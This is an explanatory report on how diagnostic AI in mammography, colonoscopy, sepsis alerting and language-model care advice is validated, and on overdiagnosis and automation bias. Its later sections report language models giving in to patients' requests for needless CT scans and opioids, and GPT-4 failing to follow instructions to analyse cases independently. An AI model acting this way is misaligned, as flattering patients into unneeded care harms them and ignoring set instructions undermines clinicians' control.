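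Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) overstates the result by presenting it as a 12% reduction, because the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59) and fewer larger than two centimetres (38 against 48). Both differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

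### Mammography in Germany

The German PRAIM study is over four times as large as MASAI, but it was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened at 12 sites. The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use software from Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers.

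The software had two thresholds. It tagged the 56.7% of examinations that scored below the lower one as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination clear but it scored above the higher one, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. There were fewer than two recalls without cancer for each cancer found, although the second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway.

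| Result per 1,000 women, after adjustment | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Biopsies | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| All cancers | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive cancers | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Before adjustment, the AI group had the higher recall rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. But the two groups were not alike, because some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations it had tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues therefore weighted the data to balance the groups by radiologist and by the software's tag. When they ran the same method on a sham intervention, they found almost no effect, which is a good sign. Still, unlike MASAI's, their claim that AI did not increase recalls depends on the weighting.

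The extra cancers found in PRAIM look less valuable than those in MASAI. AI support added about one cancer per 1,000 women, and roughly 0.6 of that was ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never spread. Detection of DCIS rose by 68%, while detection of invasive cancer rose by only 8%, an increase that could be due to chance. Among the invasive cancers, radiologists using AI found more grade 1 tumours and fewer grade 3 tumours, the most aggressive grade.

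### Colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and can remove a growth, or polyp, on sight. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software highlights anything in the video that resembles a polyp, and the doctor may remove it seconds later. Most trials measure CADe's performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are benign growths, a few of which turn into cancer over several years.

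Computer-aided detection (CADe) usually raises the adenoma detection rate. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients, and the three products with the strongest evidence raised the rate by 15%, 18% and 26%. But the effect can disappear in ordinary practice. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* describes a randomised trial that analysed 497 patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. Experienced doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with the software and 37.7% without it, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

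According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy*, many of the extra growths are diminutive adenomas (5 mm across or less), while gains in advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, are smaller or inconsistent. Doctors may also remove more growths that could never have become cancer.

*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a randomised trial of 1,356 people in Taiwan. Computer assistance significantly raised adenoma detection only among people who had already had a positive stool test, a subgroup the researchers treated as exploratory. Diminutive adenomas accounted for the rise, and under American guidelines, finding them meant patients should return sooner for another colonoscopy.

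In March 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) declined to recommend for or against CADe. Its panel reviewed 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 participants, according to Patient Care Online (2025). Those trials mainly measured what doctors found on the day, so the panel also used a computer simulation to look further ahead. Communications of the ACM's *AI's Benefits Can Be Marginal in Medicine* gives the panel's estimates for every 10,000 people:

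- 11 fewer colorectal cancers
- 2 fewer deaths from colorectal cancer
- 635 more follow-up colonoscopies

That is about 58 extra colonoscopies per cancer prevented and about 318 per death prevented. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* rates the certainty of the long-term evidence as very low, so the real ratios could be much higher or lower.

The panel was divided. Dennis Shung, a lead author of the guideline, told *Communications of the ACM* that some members felt strongly that patients should have the technology because it might catch a polyp that would become cancer. *The BMJ*, which had collaborated with the AGA on the evidence review, published a recommendation against CADe shortly afterwards (*The Hospitalist*, 2025). Two groups can agree on the numbers and still disagree about p because they differ on how many colonoscopies are justified to prevent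 one cancer.

Doctors decide when a patient should return partly by counting the adenomas they removed, so the follow-up rule is an action threshold too. If guidelines gave less weight to diminutive adenomas, the same software would lead to fewer repeat colonoscopies, but some patients might wait too long for their next one.

### The dispute over overdiagnosis

Researchers who expect AI to reduce needless procedures are usually thinking of false alarms. Wang and colleagues argue that false positives and unnecessary follow-up cause more of the daily burden in breast screening than overdiagnosis does. They think AI could help most with BI-RADS 4A findings, which have a 2% to 10% chance of being cancer. In one hospital's records of 2,433 biopsied cases, 1,083 were in this category, and about 8.8% of those were cancer. Nearly 990 patients therefore had a needle biopsy of a benign finding. Software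 that could safely identify even half of these benign findings would prevent many biopsies, but it would have to miss very few of the roughly 95 cancers.

PRAIM modestly supports this view. With AI, the share of biopsies that confirmed cancer rose from 59.2% to 64.5%, and benign biopsies fell from about 3.9 to 3.7 per 1,000 women. The total number of biopsies still rose because radiologists sent more women with cancer for biopsy.

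Critics of AI screening worry about those additional women. In a 2019 argument quoted by the Lown Institute, the physicians Adewole Adamson and Gil Welch accept that algorithms will diagnose early cancer more consistently than people do, but doubt that algorithms will be better at telling which tumours will cause symptoms or death. The way developers train the software supports this doubt. Vara's models, for example, learned from radiology reports, marked-up images and biopsy results, none of which can reveal overdiagnosis.

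Pagel (2025) points out in *AI in the NHS* that overdiagnosis can also make a screening programme look successful. Suppose a hospital treats 100 people with dangerous cancers and 80 of them survive. If it also treats 100 people with harmless cancers, and they all survive, its survival rate rises from 80% to 90%. The same 20 people still die, and 100 people have had treatment they did not need.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers found in MASAI were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That inference is weak, because a harmless cancer would also be small and would not have reached the lymph nodes. The extra triple-negative cancers are better evidence of benefit, though there were only ten.

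The two sides are therefore less opposed than they appear, because a system can reduce benign biopsies and increase overdiagnosis at the same time. PRAIM's figures are consistent with both effects. There is now fairly strong evidence that AI support in mammography need not cause many more false alarms, but it is still unknown how many of the extra cancers AI detects are harmless.

### What follow-up would settle it

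The interval cancer rates in MASAI work out at about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI. Adding the cancers found at screening gives totals of about 420 and 355. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of women with cancer, so the AI group has had about 65 extra diagnoses so far. Some may be due to chance. The rest are cancers that, without AI support, would have been diagnosed later or never.

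Researchers could tell earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis by continuing to count cancers in both groups. If AI only brought diagnoses forward, the group screened without it should catch up over the next few screening rounds, with more cancers, and more advanced ones, than the AI group. If a gap remains after many years, it is probably overdiagnosis. The comparison works best if radiologists keep reading the second group's mammograms without AI. Otherwise the software will find harmless cancers in that group too, and the gap will close even if AI causes overdiagnosis. Keeping a group without AI will be hard if Swedish programmes adopt it for everyone.

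The same uncertainty affects the sensitivity figure. If all 65 extra cancers were harmless, excluding them would lower the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to about 77%, closer to the 73.8% without AI.

In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts for scans the AI had scored as suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues plan to review these cases after two to three years. If many of the women turn out to have invasive cancer, the radiologists were too quick to dismiss the alerts, but if few do, the rejections spared women needless tests. For colonoscopy, only trials that count cancers and deaths over many years could replace the AGA's simulation.

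### Delays for other patients

Each person flagged for further tests takes an appointment that someone else may have wanted. In the screening example, B sends about 301 more people per 10,000 for further tests than A. If the clinic can see 50 of them a week, that adds about six weeks of work. A woman who has found a lump herself joins the same queue, but net benefit doesn't include the effect of a longer wait on her because it is calculated only from the people screened.

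The best evidence for this effect comes from the NHS-Galleri trial, which offered a blood test that looks for signs of many cancers in eight of England's 21 cancer regions. *Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (2026), by Sean Mann and colleagues, compared how waiting times changed there and in the other 13 regions. In the first year, patients in the trial regions became more likely to face a delay, as Ranji explains in *AI might get you a quicker diagnosis*. The people waiting included patients who had never taken the blood test. The regions were not chosen at random, so something else may have contributed to the delays, although the result held after the researchers adjusted for staffing and bed capacity.

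Ranji, a physician, fears that diagnostic AI could lengthen queues in the same way, but he says nobody yet knows whether it leads to more testing. That probably depends on what the AI is used for. MASAI's AI group had only about 15 more recalls per 10,000 women, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings, which could free some of them to see recalled patients. The AGA estimates 635 extra colonoscopies per 10,000 people, a far larger burden, and the software does not provide the doctors and rooms for them.

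### Who should set it

A manufacturer's default threshold may not work as intended in a new place. Transpara's makers calibrated it so that about 10% of examinations would get the top score, but only 7.2% did in MASAI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography software in the British National Health Service. When the researchers ran the software on current patients at 12 sites, the mix of scores differed from that in the earlier data, so the threshold had to be recalibrated. A manufacturer also has a reason to set the threshold low, because a missed cancer can damage the product's reputation, while the hospital and its patients have to deal with the false alarms.

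The screening programme or hospital is better placed to choose the threshold. It knows how common the disease is among its patients, how selective its radiologists are and how long its queues have become. It can ask patients and clinicians for the risk, p, at which they would want the next test, then pick the setting with the highest net benefit on its own past cases. If the clinic is already full, it has good reason to use a higher p. It should also record the value it chose, so that if biopsy rates later rise, anyone who notices can check whether the threshold is the cause.

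One threshold still cannot suit every patient. A programme needs a common threshold for flagging scans because software has to treat them all in the same way, but a biopsy is a decision about one person. If a radiologist tells a woman that her chance of cancer is about 3%, she can compare it with the risk she is willing to accept, which she can't do if she hears only that the computer found something suspicious.

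## Validating a diagnostic system before use

A hospital can choose a sensible threshold only if it knows how often the software is right at each setting. Developers supply accuracy figures, but these usually come from their own data and may not hold for other patients. Validation means measuring accuracy again under conditions closer to ordinary care, then testing whether patients do better when clinicians use the system.

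### Five stages of testing

In a retrospective test, researchers run the system on past cases whose outcomes they know. The test is cheap, puts no patient at risk and can show whether the system separates ill people from healthy ones at all. It can't show how the system will perform at another hospital or what a doctor would have done with the result. If the system does no better than a simple score that clinicians already use, the developer should stop.

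External validation tests a finished system on patients from places or periods that were not used to build it. It shows whether the system stays accurate with different scanners, laboratories and patients, but not how clinicians will react to it. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, warns that evaluators need the sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold clinicians would use, not just overall measures of accuracy. A hospital should not go ahead with the system if every threshold that catches most cases also produces more flags than its staff can follow up.

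The next stage, shadow deployment, means running the system on live patients while hiding its outputs from their clinicians. Live data are messier than stored records because some results arrive late or never. The hospital learns how many alerts to expect each day and whether they come before or after doctors have noticed the problem. It doesn't learn how doctors would respond to the alerts, and a disease that both the doctors and the software miss may not be discovered for months. The project should stop if most of the correct alerts arrive after treatment has begun, or if live scores differ from the retrospective ones and nobody can explain why. The hospital also has to decide beforehand who will step in if a hidden output suggests that a patient is in danger.

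In a supervised pilot, a few clinicians use the system on real patients while a colleague reviews the cases. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in Nairobi, did something similar with AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes using a language model (software that learns from large amounts of text and generates new text). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that the early version gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. Penda saw some improvement in care and then built the version it later tested.

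A pilot can reveal confusing screens, ignored alerts and errors that clinicians fail to catch, but it is too small to measure rare harms and often too short to show lasting effects. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency*, studied similar lung-scan software at two Beijing hospitals. At one, radiologists drafted reports about 28% faster by the second year, and most of that gain came after the first year. At the other, the software saved no time in its first year. A pilot should stop if clinicians accept dangerous advice, or if they can catch the system's errors only by redoing all the work.

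A randomised trial compares patients whose clinicians have the system with patients whose clinicians don't, as MASAI did for mammography. Only this stage can reliably show that the system changed patients' outcomes. The trial may still miss rare harms, and its result may not apply to a later version of the software or to a hospital with less experienced staff. If the system leads to more procedures without improving anything that matters to patients, hospitals should not adopt it, however many extra findings it produces.

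### Faults that make a system look better than it is

The same patients can end up in both the training data and the test data. Suppose 1,000 patients have three scans each, and a developer randomly puts 80% of the scans into the training set and 20% into the test set. About 96% of the test scans will then belong to patients with at least one scan in the training set, so the system can score well by recognising people it has already seen. Dividing the data by patient instead of by scan prevents this. The usual sign of the fault is a near-perfect test result that drops sharply on new patients. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced a similar fault by letting two language models memorise the published cases from their medical benchmark. Both models scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the ones the researchers had kept private.

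Labels, the answers that a system learns from and that researchers score it against, often come from past practice. Many sepsis studies count a patient as having the disease only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If nobody noticed a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as healthy, and a system that also misses it is scored as correct. Similarly, if doctors at a hospital order too many scans, a system that copies them will look accurate while recommending needless scans. Researchers can detect this fault by having independent experts review the cases, or by counting only the predictions made before a clinician acted.

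An enriched sample contains a larger share of ill people than the clinic does, which inflates the positive predictive value, as with the prostate software earlier. Enrichment can also distort specificity. If the healthy people in the sample have nothing wrong with them at all, the software is never tested on the scars, cysts and old infections that resemble disease. In a shadow deployment, the hospital would then see far more flags than the test suggested.

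A diagnostic system can perform well on average and still fail for a subgroup of patients. Suppose it finds 92% of cases among 950 patients from the majority group and 50% among 50 patients from a minority group. Its overall sensitivity is still 89.9%. Researchers can detect the failure only if they report results for each group separately, with enough patients in each. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) found 34 registered trials of authorised AI devices. Nine reported any subgroup analysis, and three reported results by race or ethnicity. Among the cardiology trials, 42% excluded pregnant women altogether.

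Researchers also often measure the software's accuracy without the clinician who will use it. MASAI's radiologists often overruled the software's highest scores, so nobody could have predicted the number of recalls from the scores alone. Clinicians can also make the software worse. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 language models and found that some repeated harmful next steps that a clinician had suggested. Running a model several times and keeping only the steps that appeared in most of its answers removed many of these, and for ten of the models it would have removed every suggestion in the most dangerous category. Testing the models alone would not have revealed this problem. To find it, researchers have to compare the accuracy of the software alone with that of the clinician and software together.

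### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes electronic health records software used across the United States. In 2018 it released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

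Wong had also led the best-known external validation of the first version, published in 2021. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues' summary, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. If 70 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis, the model would generate alerts for 180 patients, of whom only 23, or about one in eight, would have sepsis. It would miss the other 47 patients with sepsis. Each of the 157 false alerts could lead to unnecessary blood tests and antibiotics.

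Other hospitals got very different results. Accuracy is often measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of the first version with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Wong and colleagues list Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which covered two county emergency departments, among the evaluations that found poor performance.

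Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor results. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Some evaluations compared its scores with labels that did not come from clinical criteria. The model also didn't transfer well between hospitals.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the original formula with a large set of decision trees, addressed the earlier faults and let each hospital adjust the model using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They set the threshold at each system so that the model detected 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

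| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded because they began in the first hour, before a blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

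The second version is clearly better than the first, which ran silently on the same patients and had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. The second version also performed nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, whereas the first version's performance fell.

The table also shows why each hospital has to run its own test. If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, because it needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60%. The researchers left out patients whose sepsis began in the first hour, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if there is no blood count yet. If those patients count as missed, the model's sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

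The alerts are still often wrong. In the table's positive predictive values, a visit counts as a success if the model flags the patient at any time before sepsis begins. But staff have to respond to individual alerts, and they would have had to check or silence about 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

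The study has one of the faults described above, because its definition of sepsis depends on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and so appear correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced the new model, which suggests that any such effect was small. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for care. A hospital that skips shadow deployment may therefore find it hard to do later. The study also didn't measure whether the new model saves lives.

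### How many patients a test needs

Suppose a hospital expects its screening software to have a sensitivity of 90% and wants to measure it to within five percentage points. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives the number of patients with the disease that it needs:

n = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² = 138.3, or 139 patients

The 1.96 sets the level of confidence, 0.90 and 0.10 are the expected shares of cases that the software catches and misses, and 0.05 is the margin of error. Only people with the disease count towards the 139. If 0.6% of the people screened have it, as in the earlier screening example, the hospital has to screen 139 ÷ 0.006, or about 23,000 people. Screening that many gives it about an even chance of finding 139 cases, and it would need to screen nearly 27,000 to be 95% sure. A margin of three points instead of five raises the requirement to 385 cases, or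 about 64,000 people screened. Measuring sensitivity to within five points in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population requires screening about 230,000 people.

A hospital that screens 5,000 people a year would expect only 30 cases. If the software caught 27 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anything from 74% to 97%. The hospital still has several options:

- It can pool results with other hospitals. The four health systems in the Epic study each analysed their own patients in the same way and shared only the results.
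- It can search its archive. At 30 cases a year, 139 cases take just under five years to accumulate, and the hospital can add a random sample of people without the disease. That is an enriched sample, so the hospital has to recalculate the positive predictive value using the real prevalence.
- It can measure what 5,000 people are enough to measure. They would pin down a specificity of 92% to within one point, which is enough to forecast the number of false alarms.
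- It can use the small sample to rule out a disaster. Software with a true sensitivity of 90% would miss eight or more of 30 cases less than 1% of the time, so a result that bad is a good reason to stop.

If the hospital goes ahead with fewer cases than it needs, it should keep the existing safeguard, such as a second radiologist who reads without the software, and continue counting missed cases. People whom the software clears rarely have a biopsy, so the hospital has to find missed cancers by following these people up or checking a cancer registry. Otherwise, it will count missed cancers as correct results.

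### What a study has to report

Readers can spot these faults only if researchers describe what they did. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, a 2021 protocol for the STARD-AI checklist, explains that researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without AI-specific guidance. Three checklists now cover different stages of testing.

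| Checklist | Type of study | What researchers have to report |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy, including retrospective tests and external validation | Where the data and labels came from, how the researchers separated training and test data, which version and threshold they tested, and how they examined bias between groups |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use with real patients, such as a supervised pilot | Who used the system and with what training, how it fitted into their work, how often they followed its advice, what errors and harms occurred, and whether the software changed during the study |
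| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trial | Which version the clinicians used, which patients and input data were eligible, how the researchers handled poor or missing data, how the output influenced decisions, and what errors the system made |

These checklists cover how a study is reported, so a researcher can follow every item and still describe a system that performs badly or a trial that measured the wrong outcome. But a hospital can ask a seller for the same information, and a seller that can't say which patients were in its test data has probably not tested the system well enough.

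### The evidence behind authorised devices

Most AI devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer doesn't have to test the product prospectively on patients.

Estimates of how many devices have clinical evidence vary widely because researchers count different things. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 505 (56%) of 903 devices authorised up to August 2024 had a publicly reported clinical performance study. Of 1,357 devices authorised up to December 2025, Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 34 (2.5%) to a registered trial. Of those trials, 28 measured accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health, three measured processes such as speed of work, and three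 measured outcomes that directly affect patients, such as death or serious illness.

The title of their study presents those three as the only devices ever tested on patient outcomes, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. They found trials through links in the FDA's summaries and acknowledge that they may have missed others. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, so this method could easily have overlooked academic trials like MASAI. The true number is probably higher than three, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that very few devices have this kind of evidence.

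Devices without a reported study have more recalls. The following figures are from Ren and colleagues:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

A device with no study was three times as likely to be recalled as a device with one, but much of that difference may have other causes. Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, since hardware can also fail in ways unrelated to AI. After adjusting for this and other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, with large uncertainty around both figures. Devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall risk of those with a study, but the data are compatible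 with anything from 0.84 to 3.52 times.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link between missing validation and recalls. Of 950 devices, 60 had been involved in 182 recalls, and the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. This estimate was adjusted for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware, which may partly explain why it is higher. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Better testing before sale might catch problems that appear so soon.

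A reported study is also not necessarily a good one. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, the source of the list of 903 devices, reports that details of the study design were available for only four of the 13 recalled devices with clinical studies. Recalls are also a poor measure of needless procedures, because software that finds many harmless cancers is working as designed, so nobody has an obvious reason to recall it.

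### Language models that recommend care

Language models can recommend almost any test or treatment, so researchers can't validate them with a single sensitivity and specificity. In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues instead adapted 100 cases from questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and medical experts rated 4,249 possible actions on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 meant that taking the action could severely harm the patient, and a 9 meant that omitting it could.

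The study focused on 20 recent general language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% if nothing had been done for any patient. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which suggests that these systems more often endanger patients by recommending too little than too much.

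However, NOHARM is not designed to catch all unnecessary care. The experts rated only medical harm to the patient, and many wasteful actions fall in the middle of the scale, where they don't count as harmful. An unneeded scan that probably won't injure anyone may not affect a model's harm rate. A developer could therefore reduce that rate partly by tuning the model to recommend more tests, which would make the harm rate another proxy that encourages over-optimised procedures.

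*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how often five models recommended unnecessary care. The researchers asked the models whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. Most models recommended unnecessary care more often than doctors did. GPT-4o matched the majority view of three doctors in 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more often than individual doctors did, but its accuracy fell by about ten points when the researchers rewrote the patient's description in more emotional or colloquial language. Newer models may do better than the older ones tested. The study also defined unnecessary care as more care than most doctors would recommend, so it can't detect needless tests that doctors also favour.

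Patients can also persuade a model to order tests or drugs. In the simulated emergency consultations of *SycoEval-EM* (2026), models agreed to 44.0% of requests for unneeded CT scans and 27.2% of requests for opioids. The researchers suggest that the dangers of opioids are more prominent in training text, while the harms of a needless scan, such as radiation and chance findings that lead to further procedures, are less obvious. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

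Scoring all these answers is difficult. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses a panel of language models to judge harm, cites an earlier study in which such judges agreed on absolute scores barely more than chance would predict. Wu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having software match each recommendation to the experts' ratings. The software agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

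A good benchmark score doesn't show that patients will benefit. In a randomised study within NOHARM, 101 doctors wrote better treatment plans with AI than without it. But they often left out good suggestions from the AI and still scored lower than many of the models did alone. The study judged written plans and had no patients to follow up.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports a study of 39,849 real patient visits at Penda's clinics. Clinicians using AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI makes the model behind the tool and took part in the study, so independent confirmation was important. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a later randomised trial covering nearly 10,000 patient visits. Six Kenyan family doctors graded the notes and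 judged that clinicians with the tool produced better diagnoses and treatment plans.

WEMU reports 23% fewer treatment failures, such as deaths or unresolved symptoms, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial did not show that patients recovered better. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Needless tests and prescriptions are probably much more common than treatment failures, so a smaller trial could measure them if it counted all tests and prescriptions in both groups and had independent doctors judge which were needless.

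## Deciding where a clinician must review the AI's advice

Hospitals usually guard against bad AI advice by having a clinician check it before anyone acts on it. This check can take several forms. MASAI's software sorted the mammograms before radiologists read them, PRAIM's safety-net alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged a scan clear, and Penda's tool commented on notes a clinician had already written. The form determines what the clinician knows before seeing the advice and whether a clinician looks at every case.

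| Arrangement | Benefit | Typical failure | Unsuitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician decides first, then sees the AI's advice | The clinician forms an opinion that the software can't influence, and any disagreement is visible | It takes longer, and the clinician may still give up a correct answer | Emergencies, and work with too many cases for two looks |
| The clinician sees the case and the advice together | It is quick and can point out things the clinician would miss | The clinician looks where the software points and accepts its answer | Irreversible decisions with serious consequences |
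| The AI sorts cases, and clinicians read only some of them or read some more closely | Clinicians have more time for difficult cases | A patient whom the software wrongly sorts as low-risk gets little attention | Rare diseases, and patients unlike those in the software's test data |
| The AI acts alone on low-risk cases | Patients don't wait, and clinicians save the most time | Nobody notices an error until the patient comes back ill | Invasive procedures, and choices that depend on what the patient wants |

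MASAI does not directly support letting software act alone, because a radiologist still read every scan. Wu and colleagues nevertheless expect health systems to move from checking every output to auditing the system as a whole, partly because clinicians are scarce and partly because nobody can concentrate on an endless stream of recommendations.

### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors should form an opinion before seeing the AI's. They gave 70 American doctors a customised version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and up to six written cases based on real patients. One group saw the AI's analysis from the start. The other group wrote down their own answers, then saw the analysis and could revise them.

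Doctors who saw the AI's advice first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the advice. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did about 9% better than the AI-second group. Deciding before seeing the advice therefore did not make the doctors more accurate. But an independent opinion is most useful when the AI is wrong, and the AI gave few bad answers in this study. On its own, it scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract.

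In the trial, the doctors' answers may also have influenced the model's. Doctors in the AI-second group pasted their own answers into the system. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering these answers, but the transcripts suggested that it often didn't. A doctor who asks for a second opinion this way may get back a version of their own. A hospital that wants two separate opinions should withhold the doctor's answer from the model until the model has produced its own.

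Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what happens when the AI is wrong more often. They asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each without help. The doctors then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones.

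In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. These groups are small, and doctors who already doubted themselves may have been readier to see support in a citation. But the result shows that doctors can still abandon a correct answer after writing it down first. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that junior specialists also occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis after reading the AI's suggestion.

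### Wrong suggestions on scans and slides

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

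| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow an AI suggestion that was too high, an error that can lead to a needless biopsy instead of a repeat scan.

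The experiment probably exaggerates how often this happens in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated and that 12 errors in 40 cases is a high rate. Diagnostic Imaging also reports that the radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may simply have been hard to read. But that would not easily explain why accuracy fell by about 60 points among the least experienced radiologists and 37 among the most experienced.

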